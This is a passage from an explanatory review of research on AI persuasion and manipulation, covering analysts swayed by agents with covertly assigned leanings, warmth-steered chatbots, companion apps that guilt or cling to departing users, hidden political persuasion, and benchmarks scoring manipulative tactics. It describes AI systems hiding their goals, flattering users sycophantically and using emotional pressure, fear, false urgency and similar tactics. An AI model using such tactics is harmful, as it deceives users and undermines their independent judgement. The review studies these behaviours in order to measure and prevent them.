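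An older experiment without AI is a stronger case of people failing to notice influence. The Transmitter describes how researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices swayed them and a group of students equally. The students admitted this, whereas the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. Claude's analysts made no such denial, and they had received arguments rather than just a number.

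The missing acknowledgement matters more to the report's readers. A board will take a well-argued justification from a qualified analyst as evidence that the analyst weighed the options. If ten analysts hand in the same argument, the board may think that ten people reached it separately. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

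None of the analysts guessed that someone had assigned the agent its views. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six of them worked out that the study was about AI's influence on people's decisions.

### Fewer serious errors

The agent also helped the analysts a good deal. Another 11 people recruited for the study chose to work without AI. Reviewers who did not know which reports had involved the agent found serious errors of method or coding in six of the 11 reports written without it (55%) and three of the 50 written with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

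The gap in errors is probably too large to be due to chance, but the agent may not account for all of it. The trial randomised which option each agent favoured, but not who worked with an agent. The 11 people who worked alone had chosen to, and people who avoid AI tools may differ from those who use them, for example in how recently they have practised this kind of coding.

Even if the agent deserves most of the credit, that doesn't justify accepting its lean, because it can check an analyst's code for mistakes without favoring harvest per hectare over harvest per dollar.

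### One task, and an agent told to take sides

The trial had 50 analysts do one task with made-up data. They knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Wright suggests that seasoned farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. Someone who has watched members struggle to pay for fertiliser would probably have an opinion on whether to count costs.

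Researchers often register an analysis plan before collecting data so that they cannot later pick the analysis with the most striking result. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after 17 participants had started. The late registration is a reason for some caution about the finer comparisons, but it could hardly explain the difference between 50% and 86% agreement.

Ordinary agents, which have no secret instruction to take a side, may also lean toward particular options. When the researchers ran the agent without such an instruction, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Leans assigned by coin flip cancel out over many analysts, but a lean built into a popular model could push thousands of analyses in the same direction. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that apparent agreement among experts might then reflect the model's lean. However, an agent without the instruction might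 argue less firmly for the options it picks, and the trial did not measure how many people would follow it.

Other research suggests that a model's opinions affect its analysis only in some circumstances. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured what agents already believed about several topics, then gave them identical numbers presented as evidence about different claims. In all three areas tested, agents were most likely to conclude that the numbers supported a claim when it matched their beliefs, and least likely when it contradicted them. But *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents an anti-immigration opinion and asked them to analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and their estimates barely changed. Human researchers' views on immigration had affected their results on the same question. An opinion about the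 subject may affect an analysis less than a preference for a particular method, which is what the coin flips gave Claude.

### Honest arguments and the tests for manipulation

The economist Alex Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, according to a Chinese-language quotation in 新智元. "Subconscious" is an odd word for arguments that the analysts read on a screen and could repeat an hour later, though influence can be manipulative without being subconscious.

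The agent's advice most clearly counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence test. The analysts could see the agent's arguments but not why it had taken that side. They could reasonably assume that its advice reflected an assessment of their problem, and the researchers had deliberately made that assumption false. For Susser and colleagues, this is enough to make the advice manipulative, even if every sentence was true. Yet under the same test, an ordinary agent whose lean came from its training would not be manipulative, because nobody intended the lean.

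On Noggle's Mistake Account, the answer depends on why an analyst gave way. Choosing harvest per hectare was not itself a mistake. But while a knowledgeable colleague's preference is usually some evidence for an option, the agent's preference was set by a coin toss and was no evidence. Analysts who switched because the agent seemed to know better therefore made a mistake. Those who switched because of its argument may not have, unless hearing only one side made a close call look clear. The trial's results don't distinguish these groups. Researchers could start to do so by having the agent give some analysts the same arguments while telling them that it had no preference.

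Klenk's account is harder to apply. The agent's instructions ruled out tricks, even effective ones, and told it to give way to clear evidence. This shows more concern for reasons than Klenk's vote-seeking politician has. But the agent mostly left out the reasons for the option it argued against, and would have argued for that option just as firmly if the coin had landed the other way.

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' framework, most of the agent's replies would probably count as rational persuasion, because they relied on relevant facts and sound reasons. A tester might still mark some as cherry-picking. Sunstein's definition is also fairly favourable to the agent, since the analysts had time to reflect and could ask for the other side whenever they liked.

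Much of the disagreement arises because the analysts thought the agent was an adviser, when the researchers had set it up as an advocate. Telling the analysts this would remove the main reason for calling its influence manipulation. It might not reduce that influence much, since the labels in the bookshop experiment had little effect.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could point out when the work has reached a judgement call, so that the analyst does not mistake the choice for a technical detail. The agent could then present the best argument for each option, or ask what the analyst thinks before giving a view. Analysts could also state their assumptions aloud.

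The trial did not test any of these ideas, and its results give some reason to doubt that asking first would be enough. Analysts who had already taken a position still abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Hearing both sides looks more promising, because it supplies what the analysts lacked, but an agent that favors one side could still make that side sound better.

Organisations tend to treat an expert's signature as proof of independent judgement. The researchers recommend that they decide in advance which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. They also call for ways to measure how much experts defer to AI. A firm could adapt the study's design by occasionally randomising which option its agent favours and checking how often the final reports agree with it. Staff would have to know that such tests happen, or the firm would be repeating the deception.

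Turner, a data scientist, proposes giving the agent standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Analysts can already do this. Before signing an analysis, Turner also wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. In the Greenfields task, four choices with two options each allow only 16 combinations, and a coding agent could run them all. If the service cleared the threshold in nine of them and missed it in seven, the board would learn that its decision depended on how it defined productivity and which farms it cared about.

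## Do trust and a continuing relationship make users easier to steer?

The Greenfields analysts worked with their agent for about an hour. Someone who talks to an assistant every day builds a longer history with it, and Chaudhary and Penn expect the resulting trust to make steering easier.

The expectation that trust and a continuing relationship make users easier to steer involves several steps, and each needs its own evidence. A warm manner has to make people trust the assistant, or repeated use has to make them attached to it. They also have to tell it things that would help someone influence them. Then the trust, the attachment or the knowledge has to change a decision. Researchers have tested the early steps much more thoroughly than the last one.

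### A month with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial for AISI and the University of Oxford. About 2,000 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated government policy. Half also had a model that remembered their earlier conversations.

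A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, called a steering vector, that made the model's replies warmer when added to these numbers and colder when subtracted from them. By varying how much they added or subtracted, they made five versions of the model and could compare the effects of different levels of warmth. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and past experiences, and acted as if it were invested in the relationship. The coldest was formal and distant.

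Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

After one conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because they found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. On average, they found the two equally helpful.

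Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every week, participants rated how sad they were that the conversations had finished, and those with a warm version were 6 points sadder. Sadness rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less and less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern. The researchers estimate that one more person will show it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

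The comparison with addiction needs care because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose a paid daily activity. Warmth also had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in a parallel study whose participants had talked to the model only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Warmth made no clear difference on average, because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. About 16% of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 4% for the other versions.

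None of this shows that anyone became easier to persuade. The trial tested that by having participants discuss a moral dilemma with the model each week, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues left the results for a separate paper. The closest measure they reported was reliance, which was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions. It combines wanting to talk problems over with the AI and having used its information or advice. Higher reliance doesn't necessarily mean that people were easier to persuade, because the advice they used may have been good.

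Warmth also raised the model's score on standard tests of sycophancy, from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest. These settings covered a slightly wider range than those in the trial. If a friendlier assistant turns out to influence people more, the cause could be its manner or its habit of telling them they are right.

Other long trials have also concentrated on feelings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured psychosocial outcomes such as loneliness. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether the model knew anything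 about them. However, everyone used a model on all five days, so the trial had no comparison group without repeated use.

### Does a friendly manner create trust?

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

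The same experiment tested ways to restore doubt. One group saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong. A second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the compulsory button gives better evidence that checking itself reduces trust.

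A second experiment found no effect of warmth on trust. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people in the UK read about an imaginary city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a sum for the project's risks, and an assistant then argued that the sum was too high. Every version used the same prepared arguments. The warm versions added a greeting, praise for the question and emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies.

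The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the assistant about 7 points out of 100 less persuasive, while adding both made it nearly as persuasive as the plain version. People's decisions hardly varied between versions. With each one, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

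The two experiments may disagree because one varied whether the assistant answered conversationally, while the other added emojis to a bulleted list. Assistants are also already friendly, and participants rated even the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth. Yazan and colleagues suggest that extra praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade.

They also found that people with more trust in the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, which fits the Cambridge account. But participants rated their trust after they had decided, so being persuaded may have raised their trust instead of the other way round. In both experiments, people were using the assistant for the first time.

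### What an assistant learns about its user

In the four-week trial, people felt fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the model, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average. A warm manner from the model added only 2.5 points. The topic made a bigger difference, as people who discussed personal matters started out 4 points more comfortable than those who debated policy, and the gap grew to 9 points by the fourth week.

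*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, describes games of deception with 16,000 people, who stood to gain by withholding information if their partner was an AI. Users of an assistant have the opposite incentive, because they get better advice by explaining their situation, as the tired cinema-goer did by volunteering that the day had been hard.

Models can also draw the wrong conclusions about users from their conversations. Researchers at MIT and Penn State University collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 people, who averaged 90 queries each. They had models infer each person's political views from the conversations, then asked that person to check the result. According to Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, participants said the models had understood them accurately about half the time.

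The study compared the answers of five models with and without access to a long conversation history. Four became more agreeable when they had the history, and a condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. Random text unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, so the length of a conversation may itself matter. Models echoed a user's political outlook more only when the conversation had revealed it.

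Memory can therefore add to the sycophancy that training on users' ratings already encourages. But agreement pushes people towards what they already think, which may not be what a sponsor wants them to think. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which most of the 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. When the model had instructions to hold one position, participants' opinions moved towards that position. Nearly every conversation was sycophantic, and the sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but the researchers found no link between sycophancy and how far opinions moved.

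So few conversations were free of sycophancy that the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Sycophancy might also help a sponsor indirectly, by making people enjoy an assistant enough to keep using it, though nobody has tested that whole sequence.

### When personal data helps to persuade

In the large political experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, giving models personal information in advance made them more persuasive by less than half a point out of 100. Two well-known studies suggest that tailoring does make messages more persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality, and the matched messages did better on ratings of persuasiveness and on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Salvi,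 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when given personal information about the people it debated, persuaded them more successfully than humans did. Yazan and colleagues note that tailoring in that study worked on weak and moderate opinions, but not on strong ones.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison group. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and others in which the chatbot personalised its answers for everyone. When the researchers later compared the strategies it had used, personalisation looked most effective. They then ran a fourth experiment that included people who got no personalised answers, and found no significant difference between them and those who did. If a model is persuasive for other reasons, any strategy it uses regularly can look effective unless researchers also test the model without it.

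Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring should work only on traits that matter to the person, and that personality or moral values are better material than age or occupation. Someone may work in insurance without caring about it, for example, and an insurance analogy will not make a flood budget more appealing to them. Tailoring can also add irrelevant text. In the flood experiment, it made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

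Message length may explain some of the rest. A short advertisement has room for one appeal, so choosing the right one matters. In a long conversation, a model needs a profile less because it can learn about the listener as it goes. If that is right, personal data should help most with short messages to people who have no firm opinion, so it should help more with a cinema offer than with a debate about tax.

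### Apps that argue with a goodbye

Many companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, earn more when people stay longer, so the companies behind them have a reason to use the relationship to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to hold the user back, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used such a tactic.

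The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and randomly received either one of the five tactics or an ordinary goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, attributed to a fictional company, and rated how likely they would be to stop using its app. The last column of the table comes from this second experiment, which used a slightly plainer version of the ordinary goodbye.

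| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
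| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

The promise of one more thing kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit. The pleading and the grabbing also delayed people, but both made them much more likely to say they would warn others about the app, and more inclined to think its maker deserved to be sued. One participant in the first experiment wrote online that the companion had turned "possessive and clingy".

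The ratios in the table are large because people who got an ordinary goodbye left almost immediately. Even the most effective tactic kept people for less than another minute and a half. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. A company that counted only messages would still record them as engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations where people kept writing after one of the five tactics. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

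These tactics did not depend on a relationship. The apps used them after four exchanges, and in another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. But ten more minutes of chat is a weak test of whether a relationship matters. De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt might work better on someone who has confided in a companion for months. Such a person might also forgive it more readily than people who only read about a fictional app.

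Readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the ordinary goodbye. That included the promise of one more thing, which they did not much mind. A company therefore cannot assume that a tactic is acceptable because customers stay, and regulators should not rely on customers to punish companies that use it.

### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing the whole sequence. The researchers built a full assistant with web search and voice, and paid registered voters in three American states to use it. People who already used another assistant could give the new one a document describing their preferences, so that it knew something about them from the start. Over four weeks, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

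The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random. For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary assistant. In the final survey, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

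Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted 21 people in every 100 and the hidden campaign one, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40% of the group never encountered the message. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about 0.09 of a point. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

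The experiment also provides a direct but weak test of whether trust makes people easier to steer. People who had trusted the assistant before the hidden campaign moved by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the others moved by 0.021. Chaudhary and Penn would predict a difference in this direction, but chance alone would often produce one this large (p = 0.38). People who trust an assistant also probably differ from sceptics in other ways.

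Users exposed to the campaign found the assistant slightly more biased than the comparison group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Their trust did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as before.

These results are evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant can quietly change someone's politics through passing remarks. They are weaker evidence about purchases, because people who want to buy something usually raise the subject themselves.

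### What would test the whole chain

A full test would have to vary both the relationship and the persuasion. Kirk and colleagues varied the relationship but have not reported whether it made people easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues gave everyone the same four weeks to get used to the assistant and varied the persuasion.

Suppose researchers gave half their participants an assistant for three months and the other half the same assistant only on the last day. Everyone would say what they look for in a film and rate how much they trusted the assistant. The assistant would then recommend a film for them to pay for with their own money. A coin toss would decide whether the film was the best match for their tastes or a poorer match that a sponsor wanted to sell.

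If the long-term users accepted both kinds of recommendation more often, they would just be following advice more, which might serve them well if the assistant is honest. It would be more worrying if they had also become worse at telling a poor match from a good one. To separate the effect of trust from the effect of the assistant's knowledge about users, the researchers could let the assistant use personal information with only some people in each group, and collect the same information from the newcomers by questionnaire.

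Such a study would have to be large. If 30% of newcomers and 35% of long-term users accepted the poorer film, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. To find out whether personal information raised acceptance by five percentage points more among long-term users than among newcomers, they would need about 11,000 people in all, more than three times as many as Velez and colleagues had. They would also have to warn participants that the assistant might try to influence them, as Velez and colleagues did, and the warning might make people more careful than they are at home.

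## Should manipulation be judged by its methods or by its harm?

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, readers thought it was manipulative for a companion app to delay a departing user by promising one more thing, but they hardly minded. How serious the wrong is depends on whether one judges manipulation by its methods or its results.

On the methods view, an assistant wrongs people whenever it tries to subvert their reasoning, even if it fails or leaves them better off. On the results view, it wrongs them only if it harms them, so a guilt trip is not wrong if nobody falls for it or if it gets somebody to a doctor in time.

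Philosophers mostly favour the methods view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defenders of the claim that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. It gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would forgive the friend, but an honest conversation would have been better if it had worked. Harm cannot explain why, because she ends up equally safe either way. According to an abstract on Soziopolis, Sophie Gibert traces the wrong of manipulation to people's rights against interference, which she distinguishes from a right to act autonomously.

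The view that manipulation should be judged by its harm has more influence on law and company policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind statement, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". That wording would not cover frightening someone into a healthy choice.

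Supporters of the results view can also point out that much everyday manipulation is harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts calming a person's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is "not even typically bad". An assistant that puts a nervous user at ease may be doing the same thing. A developer who treated every manipulative remark as a fault would have trouble picking out the ones that harm people's finances or health.

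Judging manipulation by results alone can lead to different verdicts on the same act. Suppose an assistant falsely tells two users that a sale ends tonight, and only one of them buys. Counting likely harm instead of actual harm can resolve this, but that requires knowing how often the tactic works.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind count both manipulative methods and their bad results as harms. Process harm is the harm of trying to subvert someone's capacity to reason, and by their definition every manipulative act involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt also changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

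A user who ignores a false deadline suffers only process harm, as does one who buys a coat because of the deadline and finds it is just what they needed. A user who buys a coat they can't afford because of the deadline also suffers outcome harm. If an assistant gives sound, honest advice and the coat falls apart anyway, the outcome is bad but the assistant hasn't manipulated the user.

A supporter of the results view could object that the term "process harm" assumes the answer. The user who ignored the deadline is no worse off, so it would be more natural to say that the assistant wronged the user without harming them. That seems right about the wording, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should fix an assistant that invents deadlines nobody believes.

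Neither process harm nor outcome harm is easy to measure, so Akbulut and colleagues use a stand-in for each. They use propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) for process harm and efficacy (how far a conversation changes what people believe or do) for outcome harm.

### Nine studies with one-sided information

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two food supplements they preferred. They then learned more in one of three ways:

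- Cards: they turned over information cards that favoured one option, without using AI.
- Covert goal: they talked to a model that had a secret instruction to promote one option, but also an instruction not to deceive them or make things up.
- Told to manipulate: they talked to a model that had a secret goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen mix of two funds. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the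 campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed everyone afterwards.

The table gives percentages worked out from the published counts. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards or the model promoted.

| Subject and measure | Cards | Covert goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
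| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. It also changed opinions more than actions. The model and the cards differed by more than chance could easily explain on only two of the six decisions, signing petitions and staking the bonus.

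In health, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive, as they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the health conversations more repetitive and less helpful than the others. An efficacy score therefore depends heavily on what the researchers compare the model with. Because the cards were one-sided too, these scores show how much more a conversation moved people than one-sided reading did, but not how far people ended up from where balanced information would have left them.

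Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indians were less likely to move much further towards a view they already held, but more likely to sign, pay or ask for an adviser. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they may reflect how participants in each country respond to any one-sided information, or to the offer of a bonus. They are still a good reason not to assume that a test in Britain will predict results in India.

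### Three times the techniques, much the same effect

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having another language model check the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, and disparaging a group of outsiders. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal.

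The first model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the second. Yet 49% of the people it argued against switched sides, compared with 46% for the second model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions to manipulate sometimes made the AI more persuasive. In health, they raised the share of people who switched sides from 41% to 55%. In finance, 49% of people who already leaned towards the promoted fund moved at least half of their remaining money into it, compared with 42% without those instructions. But the researchers did not count manipulative techniques in these conversations, so the techniques may not have caused the difference.

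Individual techniques gave mixed results too. People changed their opinions less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. No technique was clearly linked to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

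The counts are also approximate. The language model that searched for techniques was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

These findings are consistent with the methods view, under which an attempt can be manipulative even if it fails. But they undermine one argument for that view, that a developer who reduces manipulative phrases will also protect people from bad decisions. In the policy studies, a model that used far fewer such phrases changed nearly as many people's minds.

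This supports the results view less than it might seem to. Efficacy includes changes of mind caused by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Neither fund was the wrong choice, so someone who moved from a risky fund to a steady one may have been well advised, even by a model that was secretly promoting the steady one. A high efficacy score shows that a model could do harm if someone gave it a harmful goal, but not that it has harmed anyone.

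Propensity is also a narrow measure of process harm. In both sets of conversations, the model hid its goal from beginning to end. On Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, that alone could make both models manipulative throughout, and the difference between 8.8% and 30.3% would matter much less. It would then be unsurprising that the two models had similar effects on people's policy opinions.

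### The same tactics with good and bad aims

PUPPET, a study of everyday advice by Shen and colleagues, came closer to separating methods from aims. The assistants with a hidden aim all had instructions to conceal it and could choose from the same list of tactics, such as flattery, guilt and claims of scarcity. Some aims were harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on AI, and others were benign, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope. On the methods view, both kinds of assistant wronged the people they talked to, but on the results view, only those with harmful aims are a cause for concern.

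Participants talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges about a question such as whether to start investing or trust companies with their data. Their agreement with a related statement moved by an average of 15.8 points out of 100, counting movement in either direction. People whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

Believing one of these statements is not necessarily harmful, though. A sensible person might accept one of them, "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation and did not track whether people later became dependent on AI or lost money.

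Existing detectors of manipulation hardly tracked how far people's beliefs moved, so Shen and colleagues tried predicting the movement directly. They gave four language models each conversation and the person's first rating, and had them predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 for the best existing tool, a general rating of persuasiveness.

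The predictions were still poor for individuals, missing by an average of 14 to 17 points depending on the model. Guessing that nobody would change would have missed by about 16, so only the best model, GPT-4o, clearly did better. Giving the models a person's age, job and personality made little difference. A developer could use such predictions to choose which conversations a human reviewer should read first, but not to show that an assistant doesn't change its users' beliefs.

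### Tests without people

Experiments with people are slow and, for ethical reasons, limited to small stakes. The small stakes are a particular problem for the results view, because researchers cannot deliberately do serious harm to participants' savings or health to learn how easily an assistant could. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, avoid the problem by having a language model play the user.

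*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 situations, such as a person near retirement choosing between safe and risky savings. Each model received a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and a version of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranks among the strongest of the 13 in general ability.

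Such a test can compare models under the same conditions and show what changes when a developer edits the instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.4 points for encouraging dependence and by 1.0 for emotional blackmail. The judge could also read the reasoning that each model wrote before replying, which a real user would not normally see. A developer could repeat the test after every update without exposing anyone to manipulation.

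The scores need careful interpretation. Under its instructions, the judge could count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation and was not to give zeros lightly. Fourteen people scored some of the same conversations, and their scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's, after an adjustment for how harshly each person marked.

Yue and colleagues also report that the simulated user resisted less when the assistant manipulated more, with a correlation of -0.89. That user was GPT-4o, instructed to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the assistant hit a weakness, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the script and the judge, and it can't show whether the manipulation would have led a real person close to retirement to move their savings.

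Simulated users can even distort the measurement of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the share of replies containing a manipulative technique rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the one with a covert goal. The researchers suggest that the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. The researchers could also push the model harder when no real person would read its replies.

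On some harmful topics, such as radicalisation, few people would want to wait for evidence that an AI's persuasion works before objecting to the attempt. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would agree to persuade users on such topics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

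### Two assistants that sell phone contracts

Suppose, with invented figures, that two assistants each advise 1,000 people who already have a phone contract in mind, and that each conversation has ten replies. The quiet assistant uses a manipulative phrase in 3% of its replies, and the pushy one in 30%. If the phrases occur at random, about 26% of the quiet assistant's users will see at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and about 97% of the pushy assistant's users will (1 − 0.70¹⁰).

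| Per 1,000 users | Quiet assistant | Pushy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at least one manipulative phrase | 260 | 970 |
| Change to a different contract | 400 | 100 |
| End up with a worse contract, case 1 | 300 | 80 |
| End up with a worse contract, case 2 | 20 | 80 |

Someone who judges by methods would rank the pushy assistant as worse in both cases, because it tried to manipulate nearly four times as many people. It makes no difference that 900 of its users kept the contract they had in mind.

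Someone who judges by results cannot rank the two assistants using only the first two rows. In case 1, the quiet assistant is worse because it left 300 people with a contract that suits them less. In case 2, the pushy assistant is worse because the quiet one moved 380 people to a better contract and only 20 to a worse one. The efficacy figures are the same in both cases, so a company that tested only how often people change their minds would not know which case it was in.

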